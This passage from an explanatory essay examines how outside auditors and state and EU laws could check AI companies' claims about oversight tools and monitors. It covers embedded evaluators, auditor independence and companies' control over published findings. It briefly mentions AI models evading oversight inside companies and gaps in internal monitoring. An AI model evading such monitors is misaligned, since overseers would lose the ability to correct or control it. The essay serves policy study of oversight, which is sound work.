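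Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors could expect to catch a company choosing its most favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. But these audits cover a company's overall safety practices, so the sample might never include a test of one particular code reviewer. Rerunning a test of human reviewers would also mean paying new reviewers. Given the expense, it makes sense for companies to publish a file of scores first and use auditors only for evidence that no one else outside the company can see.

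In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this partly on the grounds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to a warning. How well an oversight tool works also depends on the procedures around it.

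OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot doesn't provide the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. METR had also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, with deep access, and found gaps.

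Even full access may not settle a claim, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents can get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. If a company never compared reviewers with and without its oversight tool, its records can't supply that comparison, and the auditor's main finding should be that the evidence doesn't exist.

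### Who pays the auditor, and who edits the report

Audits require readers to trust the auditor, and in 2026 people disagreed sharply about whether readers could. One dispute is over who controls what gets published. METR (2026) disclosed that its post evaluating the GPT-5.6 Sol model had to be reviewed and approved by OpenAI's communications and legal team. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but readers can't tell what the post would have contained without that requirement. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such decisions would be political and commercial rather than technical.

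*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when an advertised figure is wrong, since customers would keep relying on the figure in the meantime.

Money and careers can influence auditors too. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators they embed, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's separate, more detailed standard. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and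 that it can't stop evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. He also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These criticisms don't show that any particular finding was biased.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the company. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. Auditors would then have less reason to fear displeasing a company, because it couldn't choose a friendlier auditor next time. The proposal's weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out.

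The auditor's independence matters less when a company can publish its scores, because anyone who distrusts the auditor's calculation can repeat it. Readers then need to trust the auditor only about the parts that must stay secret.

### What the laws reach

Laws could compel companies to disclose more, but badly chosen rules may achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

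California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The framework must address the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company, so some companies will probably describe their monitors and reviewers there. The law doesn't require them to test whether the monitors help the reviewers, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. That might cover an inflated claim about a monitor for dangerous agents, but it is unlikely to cover one about a product that catches ordinary bugs.

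New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a company's safety case relied on reviewers, an auditor might well ask for evidence about them, but the public could still see only the auditor's conclusion.

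The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing this subject. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Companies must also document their assessment of the oversight measures, but that documentation is for regulators, who can request it. A tool that reviews ordinary code wouldn't normally count as high-risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations and reports of serious incidents, and these also go mainly to regulators.

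None of these provisions requires a company to show that people with its tool judge better than people without it. SB 53's redaction rule would suit such evidence, though. It lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the full version for five years. Under a similar rule for tests of oversight tools, OpenAI would have had to give a reason for leaving out the number of scorers.
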